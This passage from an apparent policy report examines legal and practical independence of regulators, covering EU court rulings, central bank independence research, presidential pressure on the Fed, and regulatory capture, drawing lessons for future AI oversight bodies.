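SCL's *The Independence Illusion*, an early comment on the German case, argues that the Court asked for something that does not exist, because independence is always relative, even for judges. If a judge slept through the closing arguments, people would expect someone to step in, probably someone from the state. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "complete independence", but it has less force against the rules the Court later developed, which allow a government to remove a supervisor on grounds set in advance and allow courts to overturn unlawful decisions.

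Austria argued that the DSK was independent enough to supervise data protection because it already counted as an independent court or tribunal under the EU treaties and the European Convention on Human Rights. Germany, supporting Austria, added that its own constitutional law allowed limited supervision of judges. The Court rejected the comparison with courts because the directive's wording on independence had its own meaning. The result is odd, since a body could be independent enough to be a court but not to be a privacy regulator. One defence might be that regulators, unlike courts, choose whom to investigate, but the Court did not give that reason.

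Hungary's most awkward objection was that the hope of keeping a job, or of getting another public post, can cause prior compliance just as the fear of losing a job can. By the Commission's logic, Hungary said, a supervisor should never be eligible for a second term (paragraph 46). The Court did not answer this. The EDPS law, which it held up as a model, allows reappointment, and the GDPR lets each country decide whether its supervisors may serve again. The standard is uneven here, and a single long term would be more consistent. Spain set a six-year term without re-election for its telecoms regulator in 2011.

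### Telecoms: weaker words, a similar result

These rulings interpret the phrase "with complete independence", but other EU laws use different wording. The EU AI Act, for example, requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". How independent AI regulators must be therefore depends heavily on how far the courts' reasoning applies to that wording.

The telecoms directive in force in 2013 barred regulators from seeking or taking instructions, but expressly allowed supervision under national constitutional law. Its rules on dismissal were stricter. According to the text in EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai*, a government could dismiss a regulator's head or board members only if they no longer met conditions that national law had laid down in advance. The government also had to make the decision public and give its reasons to those dismissed.

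Spain merged its telecoms regulator with seven other bodies in 2013. The law's stated aims were economies of scale and a consistent approach across industries. *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017) reports that the merger included the competition commission, which had imposed more than 450 million euros in fines in its last year. The telecoms regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo Almendros, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea Garai, lost their posts less than halfway through their six-year terms. The government signed their dismissals on 11 October and backdated them to 7 October.

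Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the Hungarian ruling applied. In *Asunto C-424/15* (2016), the Court of Justice based its answer on the telecoms directive and came to a similar result. A country may merge its regulators while their members' terms are still running, but the merger alone does not justify dismissing them, and the state must have rules to ensure that any early departure does not harm independence. Spain had made transitional arrangements for its 2011 reform but none for the merger. The Court of Justice added that the risk of immediate dismissal for even one board member could raise reasonable doubts about the regulator's neutrality (paragraph 47).

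The telecoms ruling is slightly less strict than the Hungarian one. Hungary should have let Jóri finish the full term, while Spain needed rules to protect the regulator's independence if a term ended early. The Court did not specify what those rules should contain. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) has since made EU law more specific about appointments, requiring a term of at least three years for telecoms regulators and an open selection procedure based on merit.

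### Energy: independence from parliament too

The 2009 energy directives went further. They required that a regulator be able to take decisions "independently from any political body", a phrase quoted by Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella (2021) in a second case against Germany, *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18). The directives gave national regulators the task of setting or approving network tariffs (the charges for using power lines and gas pipes) or the methods for calculating them. German law let the federal government set those methods by regulation, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Länder. Some of the regulations even specified which price indices to use in valuing the networks.

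On 2 September 2021 the Court ruled that this broke EU law. *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, reports that the judgment protects the regulator's exclusive tasks from the national parliament as well as from the government. In the 2010 case the Court had assured Germany that its legislature could define a regulator's powers. But the EU had already defined the regulator's powers over network tariffs, and a national statute could not remove them.

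Germany again objected on democratic grounds. The Court replied that the regulator drew its legitimacy from EU legislation, which already set sufficiently detailed criteria for the tariffs. It added that parliament or the government could still appoint the regulator's leadership, and that parliament could scrutinise its work. Companies could also challenge the regulator's decisions before an independent body, a right the Court derives from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (paragraph 128, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment*, 2021).

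Huhta (2021), in *C-718/18 Commission v. Germany*, describes the purpose of independence in energy law as protection from short-term political pressure, so that the EU can reach its long-term aims. Economists make a similar argument about promises that governments will not keep. A minister facing an election has a reason to hold down energy bills, even if networks then go without investment.

The ruling drew sharper criticism than the privacy cases. The law firm Becker Büttner Held warned of a "super-agency" setting and applying its own law, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*. White & Case called the result "practically incompatible" with the German understanding of the rule of law, and saw it mainly as a transfer of power to EU institutions. It also saw a weakness in the Court's reliance on judicial review. Germany's Federal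 High Court gives the energy regulator wide discretion and asks only whether another method would have been "clearly superior", which companies can hardly ever prove. There is very little control over the regulator's method if judges barely examine it and parliament may not set it.

This criticism is persuasive, and it would be more so for a regulator with a vaguer mandate. The Court's argument depends on detailed EU rules that set the regulator's objectives, so a body instructed only to keep AI safe could not claim the same legitimacy.

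The decision had no immediate effect on tariffs, because the Federal High Court had already held that the German regulations would apply until the legislature replaced them. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021), accepted that it would have to change how it worked. By October the German parliament's research service had written a paper, *Aspekte der Unabhängigkeit der Bundesnetzagentur in einzelnen Rechtsgebieten* (2021), on whether the ruling extended to telecoms.

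Even in energy, governments keep some influence. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Slovakia could move the power to appoint and dismiss the regulator's head from the president to the government. Ministries could also take part in some of the regulator's procedures to protect the public interest, as long as they respected its independence, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-378/19* (2020). But current energy law limits the regulator's leaders to terms of five to seven years, renewable once, according to a table from the University of Liège (2026).

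### Rail accidents and central banks

The EU's 2004 rail safety directive required accident investigators to be independent of the rail industry, but it did not list ministers as such among the bodies they had to be independent of. Poland placed its investigators inside the transport ministry. In *Commission v Poland* (C-530/16, 2018) the Court still found a breach, because the minister who had power over the investigators also controlled the state railway businesses that they might have to blame for a crash. The government's role as an interested party was decisive here, whereas it had been one argument among several in the German privacy case. The same reasoning might help an AI oversight body whose statute mentions only independence from industry, if the government owned a stake in a developer.

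Central bank governors have the strongest remedy against removal. The statute of the European Central Bank allows a country to remove its governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions of the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor can challenge the decision directly before the Court of Justice. In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office suspended the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, during a bribery investigation. A year later, in Cases C-202/18 and C-238/18, the Court's Grand Chamber treated the suspension as a removal, because a government could otherwise get rid of a governor through indefinite suspension. The Court annulled the suspension because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct.

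Jóri could not bring such a case himself and depended on the Commission to sue Hungary. Even then, the Court could only declare that Hungary had broken the law, whereas it struck down the Latvian decision. The Latvian case also shows that protection from removal need not shield a corrupt official, since a government with sufficient evidence can still remove one.

### A gentler test for an American review court

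The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, accepted a much weaker arrangement in *Latombe v Commission* (T-553/23) on 3 September 2025. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had challenged the Commission's 2023 decision to let companies send personal data to certified firms in the United States. The decision relied partly on the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies. President Biden and the attorney general created this body through an executive order and a regulation, without an act of Congress, and the attorney general appoints its judges.

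Latombe argued that such a court was neither independent nor properly established by law. The General Court disagreed, noting that only the attorney general could dismiss the judges, and only for cause, and that neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies could improperly influence their work.

This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Hungarian ruling. Hungary could not end a supervisor's term early even through its constitution, whereas an American administration can rewrite the rules that protect the review court's judges. US law also determines how far a president must respect such protection. The legal test partly explains the difference, since a foreign country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not copy its institutions. The General Court also judged the American rules as they stood in July 2023, and noted that the Commission must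 monitor them and can suspend its decision if they change. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

### What the law requires, permits and forbids

The table applies to data protection authorities unless an entry names another field. It combines the Court's rulings with the GDPR, which is stricter than the case law in several places.

| Point of control | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
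|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A transparent procedure | Parliament or the government chooses the head | Members who hold incompatible jobs |
| Removal | A term of at least four years, with grounds for dismissal set in advance | Dismissal for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job | Ending a term early on any other ground; for central bank governors, suspension without enough evidence of serious misconduct |
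| Instructions | Freedom from direct and indirect outside influence | Review by courts; a statute that defines the authority's powers | A government power to direct, cancel or replace decisions; in energy, national laws that take over the regulator's exclusive tasks |
| Money | Adequate resources and a separate public budget | Funding from the state budget; audits that leave decisions alone | Financial control that affects independence |
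| Staffing | The authority's own staff, under its members' exclusive direction | Recruitment by a separate independent body | Managers or staff whom a ministry supervises or assesses for promotion |
| Access to information | Power to obtain the information that supervision needs | Probably, a limited right for the government to information about the authority | A minister's unconditional right to know about all the authority's work |
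| Publication | A regular public report | A duty to report to parliament | No specific rule in these cases, though a minister's power to edit findings would be an outside influence |
| Reorganisation | Transitional arrangements that let members finish their terms; in telecoms, rules that protect independence if they leave early | Merging or redesigning authorities | Using the reorganisation itself as a ground for dismissal |

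## Do legal guarantees of independence work in practice?

European judges have decided what a government may lawfully do to a regulator, without needing to ask whether legal guarantees of independence change the regulator's decisions. Economists have studied that question most closely for central banks, because almost every country has one, the laws vary widely, and inflation is easy to measure. AI oversight bodies are too new and too few for a similar study, so the evidence has to come from older institutions.

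### How researchers score a statute

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They marked each law on 16 criteria, from 0 (least independence) to 1 (most), combined the 16 marks into eight, and took a weighted average. They chose the weights themselves, but equal weights gave a very similar index.

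The table applies their method to an invented law.

| What the invented law provides | Mark | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor: six-year term (0.75); the cabinet appoints (0.25); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83); no other government job (1.00) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.142 |
| Policy: the bank alone sets it (1.00); the bank has the last word on its own objectives (1.00, counted twice); no role in the government's budget (0) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.113 |
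| Objective: stable prices alongside full employment | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Direct loans to the government: no more than 10 per cent of its revenue | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.101 |
| Lending by buying government securities: the same cap | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Terms of lending: the bank and the government agree them | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Who may borrow: only the central government | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
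| Details: cap set as a share of revenue (0.33); repayment within a year (0.67); market interest rates (0.75); the bank may buy newly issued government debt (0) | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **0.61** |

The invented central bank scores the same as Austria's did in the 1980s, and well above the US Federal Reserve, which scored 0.48. If parliament changed one clause to let the cabinet dismiss the governor whenever it likes, the score would drop only to 0.57. Abolishing the two caps on lending would lower the score about four times as much. Half of the total weight is for rules on lending to the government. Another 15 per cent goes to laws that put stable prices ahead of other goals, which concerns what the bank must do, not who can give it orders. A country can therefore score highly even if its government can easily dismiss the governor.

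Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, expanded the list to 42 points under six headings of equal weight, and scored 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The new points include who approves the bank's budget, who audits it, whether it must report regularly on its targets, and whether board members' terms are staggered. These are closer to the clauses an AI oversight body would need. But the rule on dismissing the governor now counts for even less, about 1 per cent of the total, because it is one of fourteen points under one of the six headings.

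Central banks have become more independent by law almost everywhere. Romelli counted 370 reforms, of which 279 strengthened independence and 91 weakened it, and the average independence score rose from 0.44 in the 1950s to 0.67 in 2018–2023. The trend has continued despite political attacks on central banks, with 35 reforms raising a country's score since 2016 and only 7 lowering one. Low-income countries now score almost as high as rich ones on average, mainly because a single reform raised the score of the Central Bank of West African States, which several countries share, from 0.36 to 0.81. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) introduced a newer dataset that covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Both datasets record only what the laws say, so they cannot show whether anyone obeys them.

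### Independence and inflation

The best-known result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It used average inflation from 1955 to 1988, according to *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, Macmillan's textbook chart of the data. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more erratic inflation, but political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

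Cukierman and colleagues found the same pattern in 21 industrial countries. They estimated that a law scoring 0.7 instead of 0.2 was associated with inflation of roughly 5.5 per cent a year instead of 9. Japan and Belgium were among the large exceptions. Their laws were some of the weakest in the rich world, at 0.18 and 0.17, yet prices in the 1980s rose by only 3 and 5 per cent a year. Japan's finance ministry had a strong influence over the central bank but was unusually hostile to inflation.

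When Cukierman and colleagues split their index into its parts, the limits on lending accounted for the result in rich countries. The clauses on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on who sets policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant. The US Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* makes a similar point and adds that researchers tend to neglect it.

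The central bank data give more support to removing what a minister could ask for than to protecting the head of the institution. A cap on central bank lending, for example, rules out loans that a minister might otherwise request, whoever the official in charge is. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a law that makes a testing body's results public on a fixed date, so that nobody has to decide whether to publish them and nobody can be pressured to withhold them. This is an inference from monetary policy.

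### Is the law the cause?

Countries choose their central bank laws, and a country that hates inflation may choose both an independent bank and low inflation. Posen (1995) made a version of this objection in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, arguing that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation more than most voters do, are well placed to lobby, and defend the central bank when its policies become unpopular. In this account, a country gets an independent central bank and low inflation when its financial sector is united and politically effective. Otherwise, the law granting independence lacks a political defender.

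To test this, Posen needed a measure of the financial sector's effectiveness that did not depend on inflation itself, and built one from four features of a country. The sector should be more effective if:

- its banks may offer every kind of financial service, and so have common interests;
- the central bank does not supervise them, and so gives them no reason to weaken it;
- the country is a federation;
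- its parliament has few parties.

Posen tested a measure of the financial sector's opposition to inflation on 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989, and then on a larger group that added 15 developing countries. Posen concluded that both central bank independence and inflation varied with this opposition, and that independence without political support might not lower inflation in the long run.

The four features measure the lobbying power of banks only indirectly. Federalism and party systems affect many other things, some of which could also affect inflation. But Posen also challenged the central economic argument for independence. According to that argument, if the public believed an independent central bank's promises, people would lower their wage and price demands as soon as the bank announced a tighter policy, and inflation would fall with few job losses. Posen cites three studies,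 one of them Posen's own, in which reducing inflation caused no less unemployment in countries with independent central banks, and seemed to cause more. Independent banks may have had lower inflation because they were willing to tolerate unemployment, and not because the public believed their promises.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, analysed many explanations together, including how open a country is to trade and how badly its government needs the revenue from printing money. Earlier studies had usually looked at central bank independence and only one or two other factors. In the fuller analysis, independence mattered relatively little, and these economic conditions mattered more. The simple correlation between legal independence and low inflation therefore overstates what a statute can do. The laws may still have an effect, since a legal index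 is a crude measure, and crude measures tend to look less important when tested alongside other factors.

Posen argues that central bank independence depends on support from commercial banks, an organised, wealthy group that wanted the central bank to be strict about inflation. The best-organised group with an interest in AI oversight is the AI industry, and developers will not reliably want a strict overseer of their own products. If an AI regulator also needs powerful supporters to stay independent, it would have to find them elsewhere, perhaps among insurers, professional bodies or the businesses that buy AI systems.

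### Where the law and the practice part company

In the 51 developing countries that Cukierman and colleagues examined, the score for legal independence did not predict inflation. The laws scored about the same in both groups of countries, with medians of 0.33 and 0.34. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua all had laws that scored above the median and some of the highest inflation in the world.

How often the central bank governor changed did predict inflation in these countries. Argentine law gave governors four-year terms, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average governor lasted about a year. Cukierman and colleagues estimate that, across the developing countries, a change of governor every two years instead of every five was associated with inflation of about 24 per cent instead of 12.

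Turnover among governors is a better measure than the law here, but it also has weaknesses. High inflation may cause governors to lose their jobs, rather than the other way round. Cukierman and colleagues compared each period with the one before and found effects in both directions, with rapid turnover preceding high inflation and vice versa, which they call a vicious circle. They also suspected that the governors of Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain, who hardly ever changed, were obedient rather than independent.

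The legal length of a central bank governor's term had only a small effect on how long governors actually stayed. Cukierman and colleagues also calculated how far governors' time in office fell short of the legal term in each country, but this added no information beyond the turnover rate. A governor who leaves after two years seems to be about equally weak whether the legal term was three years or eight.

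*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) offers an explanation of why the same law works in one country and fails in another. A government that faces few checks can ignore a reform. One that faces strong checks probably had fairly sensible policies already, so there is little to improve. The law should therefore do most good where checks are moderate, because politicians there can still pursue bad policies but can't break the new rules.

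Acemoglu and colleagues tested this theory on 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, using an existing index of how far other institutions limit a country's leader. Inflation fell after reform in countries with middling limits, but reform had no effect where limits were strongest. It usually had no effect where limits were weakest either, but the data could not clearly separate these countries from the middle group. The half of the theory that says reform fails under weak institutions therefore has less support. They stress that these are correlations. Several countries reformed their central banks as part of a broader effort to reduce inflation, and in some of them inflation had begun to fall years earlier.

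Zimbabwe is an extreme case of legal independence failing in practice. In 1995, after pressure from the International Monetary Fund, it gave its central bank a separate budget and a single objective, controlling inflation. Robert Mugabe stayed in power, and inflation later soared.

Even a reform that works may shift the problem to another area of policy, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana of Colombia bought political support partly by having the central bank hand out easy credit. Two decades later President Ernesto Samper also needed support, after the revelation that he had taken money from a drug cartel. The bank was independent by then, so he raised public-sector pay and military spending instead. Government spending tended to rise in the countries where reform had reduced inflation, although this result was less robust than the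 one on inflation.

If the seesaw effect applies to AI oversight, protecting one of the eight points of control would make the other seven more useful to anyone who wants influence.

### Pressure that leaves the law untouched

The United States has strong political checks, and the Federal Reserve's governors have long had legal protection from dismissal, but presidents have still put pressure on the Fed. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) counted more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials between 1933 and 2016 in the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama. The average contact lasted 53 minutes, and 92 per cent were with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts in less than six years, while Bill Clinton had 6 in eight years.

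A president may contact the Fed simply to get advice in a recession, so contact alone doesn't show pressure. Drechsel therefore built the analysis around an episode with unusually good evidence of motive. In 1971 Nixon wanted a booming economy before the 1972 election. He had appointed an old friend, Arthur Burns, to chair the Fed, and joked at the swearing-in that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that Nixon's views "are the ones that should be followed". The two met 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. The secret White House tapes recorded Nixon telling an adviser that "war is going to be declared if he [Burns] doesn't come around some."

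Burns seems to have done what Nixon wanted. Interest rates fell further than the state of the economy explains. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's policy committee were for a tighter policy than the one Burns got through, while 12 of the 17 after it were for a looser one. Burns's private diary records the pressure on him and his reassurances to Nixon about the money supply, but Drechsel concedes that it contains no "smoking gun". One historian believes that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power and would have kept policy loose anyway.

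Drechsel then used a statistical model of the economy to look for other episodes like this one. Drechsel assumed that a burst of pressure raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and that such a burst was the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and, after several years, raised prices by about 4 per cent. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7 per cent over a decade. There was no sign that pressure increased output.

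The 7 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The model assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later, larger rise is a finding. That rise is also uncertain, because the ranges that should contain the true effect with 68 per cent probability exclude zero at some points in time but not all. The calculation also treats all the contacts as pressure. However, Drechsel got similar results after adding evidence on Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s, and found signs of pressure under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter as well.

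Almost every standard measure of independence would miss this case. Congress did not change the law, so a legal index would show no change in the Fed's independence, and a count of dismissals would not capture the case either, because Nixon did not dismiss Burns. The case looks very much like what the EU Court of Justice calls prior compliance, except that Nixon's wishes were recorded on tape.

Counts of private contacts also miss pressure applied in public, which Donald Trump preferred. The Fed chair's calendar, which is less complete than a president's, records only 9 contacts with Trump during his first term. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) collected his tweets demanding lower interest rates, from a sample covering June 2015 to January 2021, and looked at the prices of contracts whose payout depends on the Fed's future interest rate. If traders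 had thought the Fed immune to pressure, the tweets should not have affected those prices.

The tweets had a small effect. The interest rate that traders expected fell by an average of 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) within five minutes of a tweet, about as much as if traders had come to think a quarter-point cut was one percentage point more likely. For contracts more than a year ahead, the fall was 0.64 basis points. Contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting did not move. A tweet could not have affected those contracts, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of how the market works.

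Over a full day the average fall was 2.15 basis points, about eight times the five-minute fall. Across all the tweets, the daily falls total between 64 and 115 basis points, which is large compared with the 225 basis points by which the Fed had raised rates in the preceding three years. The five-minute falls total only 10 to 27 basis points. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, because traders need time to digest news, but a full day's fall also reflects news unrelated to the president.

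Bianchi and colleagues used a further model to test whether traders were right about the Fed, and found that actual interest rates did fall after the tweets. Unlike Drechsel, they found that output tended to rise afterwards, so the two studies disagree about whether a president gains anything from the pressure. They also describe how George H. W. Bush's administration publicly called for lower rates through a Treasury official, without visibly changing policy. The committee's transcripts suggest that members wanted to be seen as independent. Public pressure can make it harder for an official to give in, a drawback that the person applying it can avoid by calling privately.

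Both studies concern persuasion, and neither measures the effect of trying to dismiss a governor, as in *Trump v. Cook*.

### Other regulators

Studies of energy, telecoms, competition and financial regulators seem to contradict each other. Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, examined 16 agencies in western Europe and concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, the number of political actors able to block a change in the law, and membership of European networks of regulators also mattered.

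The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Hanretty and Koop asked whether legal protection helps on average. Maggetti asked whether any agencies are independent without it or dependent despite it, and a few such cases are enough to show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Legal protection can still help on average, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

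The measures differ as well. Hanretty and Koop measured independence by how long agency heads stayed in office. Maggetti used reports from people inside the agencies on matters such as their contacts with politicians and outside influence on their budgets. Arthur Burns would have looked independent by the first method and much less so by the second. Agencies can overstate their independence in a questionnaire but not in tenure data, though tenure data capture only the crudest kind of interference.

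*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely the government was to appoint somebody with ties to a governing party. Ministers have more reason to choose an ally when they cannot dismiss or overrule the regulator afterwards.

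Hanretty and Koop may be right that the law keeps agency heads in office, and Ennser-Jedenastik may be right that it makes governments choose them more carefully. Political influence would then shift from removal to appointment. Legal protection is not necessarily self-defeating, because a party member with a secure job can disappoint the party, and if the government loses the next election, its appointee can obstruct the next one. But in the first years, while the government that made the appointment is still in power, a strong ban on dismissal may protect an ally more than it protects the public.

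Cambini and Rondi (2017) found in *Independent Agencies, Political Interference, and Firm Investment* that European utilities invested more when an independent agency regulated them and less when politicians interfered. This fits the economic argument about broken promises, in which ministers are tempted to cut a company's prices once its power line is built, and companies that expect this invest less.

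Investment is a poor test of independence from industry, though. Companies also invest when a regulator is too generous to them, so a regulator controlled by the industry might do very well on this measure. The problem would be worse for AI, because an oversight body is sometimes meant to stop an investment from paying off. A rise in spending on data centres after the creation of an AI regulator would be weak evidence that the regulator was any good.

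### A chair who left without being dismissed

Legal limits on removing a regulator's leaders can matter little in practice, as a British case shows. In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink left as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which polices mergers and monopolies, with more than two years of his five-year term remaining. The law lets ministers remove a CMA board member only on limited grounds, such as incapacity or misbehaviour. Ministers did not claim that any of these grounds applied, and did not need to, because Bokkerink resigned.

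The government had been asking regulators for ideas to promote economic growth and was not satisfied with the CMA's. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said the next day that Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. Ministers appointed Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, as interim chair. At the time, the CMA was investigating the cloud computing market, where Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers.

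Replacing the chair did not let the government decide the outcome of the CMA's cloud inquiry. A separate group of independent panel members ran the inquiry, and a week after the change of chair they provisionally recommended that the CMA consider using its new powers against Amazon and Microsoft. Separating the chair's job from individual decisions gave some protection that the chair's own term of office did not. But others at the CMA and at other British regulators had seen ministers replace a chair they thought was not keen enough on growth.

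The EU Court's reasoning in the Hungarian case would have been of limited use in Bokkerink's case, because Bokkerink had resigned, whereas the Court observed that András Jóri had not officially done so. A law cannot make an official stay and fight a government that controls the budget, the next appointment and perhaps the official's future career. But it can make a resignation less useful to the minister, for example by giving the vacant chair to a deputy the board has already chosen. Ministers would then have to run an open competition before installing someone of their own.

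### Which protections have evidence behind them?

The best-supported protection is one that takes a decision away from everyone, as the limits on lending to governments did. Even this evidence comes from comparing countries, and almost all of it is from rich ones.

There is good evidence that security in office matters, but weaker evidence that a legal guarantee provides it. Frequent changes of governor went with much higher inflation in developing countries, and Hanretty and Koop found that the law helps heads of regulators keep their jobs. But a term of office set in law did little by itself to keep central bank governors in place, and the cases of Burns and Bokkerink show two ways round it. A guarantee presumably protects officials better if a court can quickly reinstate them, as the EU Court in effect did for Latvia's central bank governor, but none of these studies tests that.

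Appointment procedures are the safeguard in which confidence most exceeds the evidence. Lawmakers commonly rely on open competitions, expert panels and parliamentary hearings, and Ennser-Jedenastik's results suggest that these matter more as protection from dismissal gets stronger. But the research described here shows only that governments exploit their freedom to choose appointees, not that a panel or a hearing stops them.

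The same is true of separate budgets, control over staff, and duties to publish. Romelli's index usefully shows which central banks have such rules on finances and reporting, but it doesn't show whether the rules work. Research on central banks has hardly discussed access to information, because central banks, unlike many AI testing bodies, can usually get what they need.

An AI oversight body could publish a monthly log of its contacts with ministers and developers, an inexpensive protection that deserves more attention than it gets. Drechsel could measure pressure on the Fed only because officials had recorded whom the president met, when, and for how long, and the law later opened those records. It is unknown whether a log would deter anyone, and people who want to avoid it will find other ways to talk. Delay also makes such a record nearly useless as a protection. Burns's diary, for example,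 became public in 2008, some 36 years after the election Nixon was worried about.

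## How do companies gain influence over the bodies that oversee them?

A company can offer its regulator's staff their next job, and it usually knows more about its products than they do. It can spend money on the politicians who write the regulator's powers, and in some industries it employs the people who carry out the inspections. These give companies opportunities to steer an oversight body, even though they cannot dismiss it or cut its budget as a government can. It is much harder to establish that companies have used these opportunities than that they have them.

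### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry gets the regulation it wants, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that keeps out new competitors might be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each customer a few dollars, so only the firms organise. This idea is now known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

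Stigler also advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method because almost every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. They think even the standard historical example is weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the regulator would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter.

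Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who claims that it has happened should show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that others could prove the statement wrong;
2. that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry;
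3. that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

They accept that requiring intent will miss some real capture, because they think false accusations are much more common. They call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator, and weak if industry influence makes regulation worse but still better for the public than none. Stigler's followers tended to treat any capture as a reason to deregulate, which makes sense only when capture is strong.

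The first requirement is difficult to meet for AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and the experts mentioned 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### Future jobs

The best evidence that a future job can affect a regulator's decisions comes from the US patent office. Inventors usually file their applications through law firms, which like to recruit former patent examiners and can pay them far more than the office does. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners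 cannot choose easy ones from a firm they like.

Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's overall generosity and each firm's overall success. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that those patents were weaker.

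Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence against the possibility that these examiners approved certain firms' applications, and later went to work for them, just because they thought highly of those firms. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped for a job. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. And examiners who later joined a firm had favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office had not.

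This meets the first two parts of the test, since an examiner ought to apply the same standard whoever files the application. The third part, intent, is doubtful. Law firms openly recruit examiners and advertise that they have them, but Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply any explicit deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why no deal may be necessary. Officials can see whom the industry has hired in the past and behave accordingly, whereas a bribe requires an agreement that a whistleblower could expose. Intent is therefore hardest to show when influence works without anyone asking for anything. European judges faced the same difficulty with prior compliance and responded by prohibiting the risk of it.

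Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. If these lawyers had been trying to please future employers, they would probably have won smaller damages, sent fewer cases for criminal prosecution and charged fewer chief executives.

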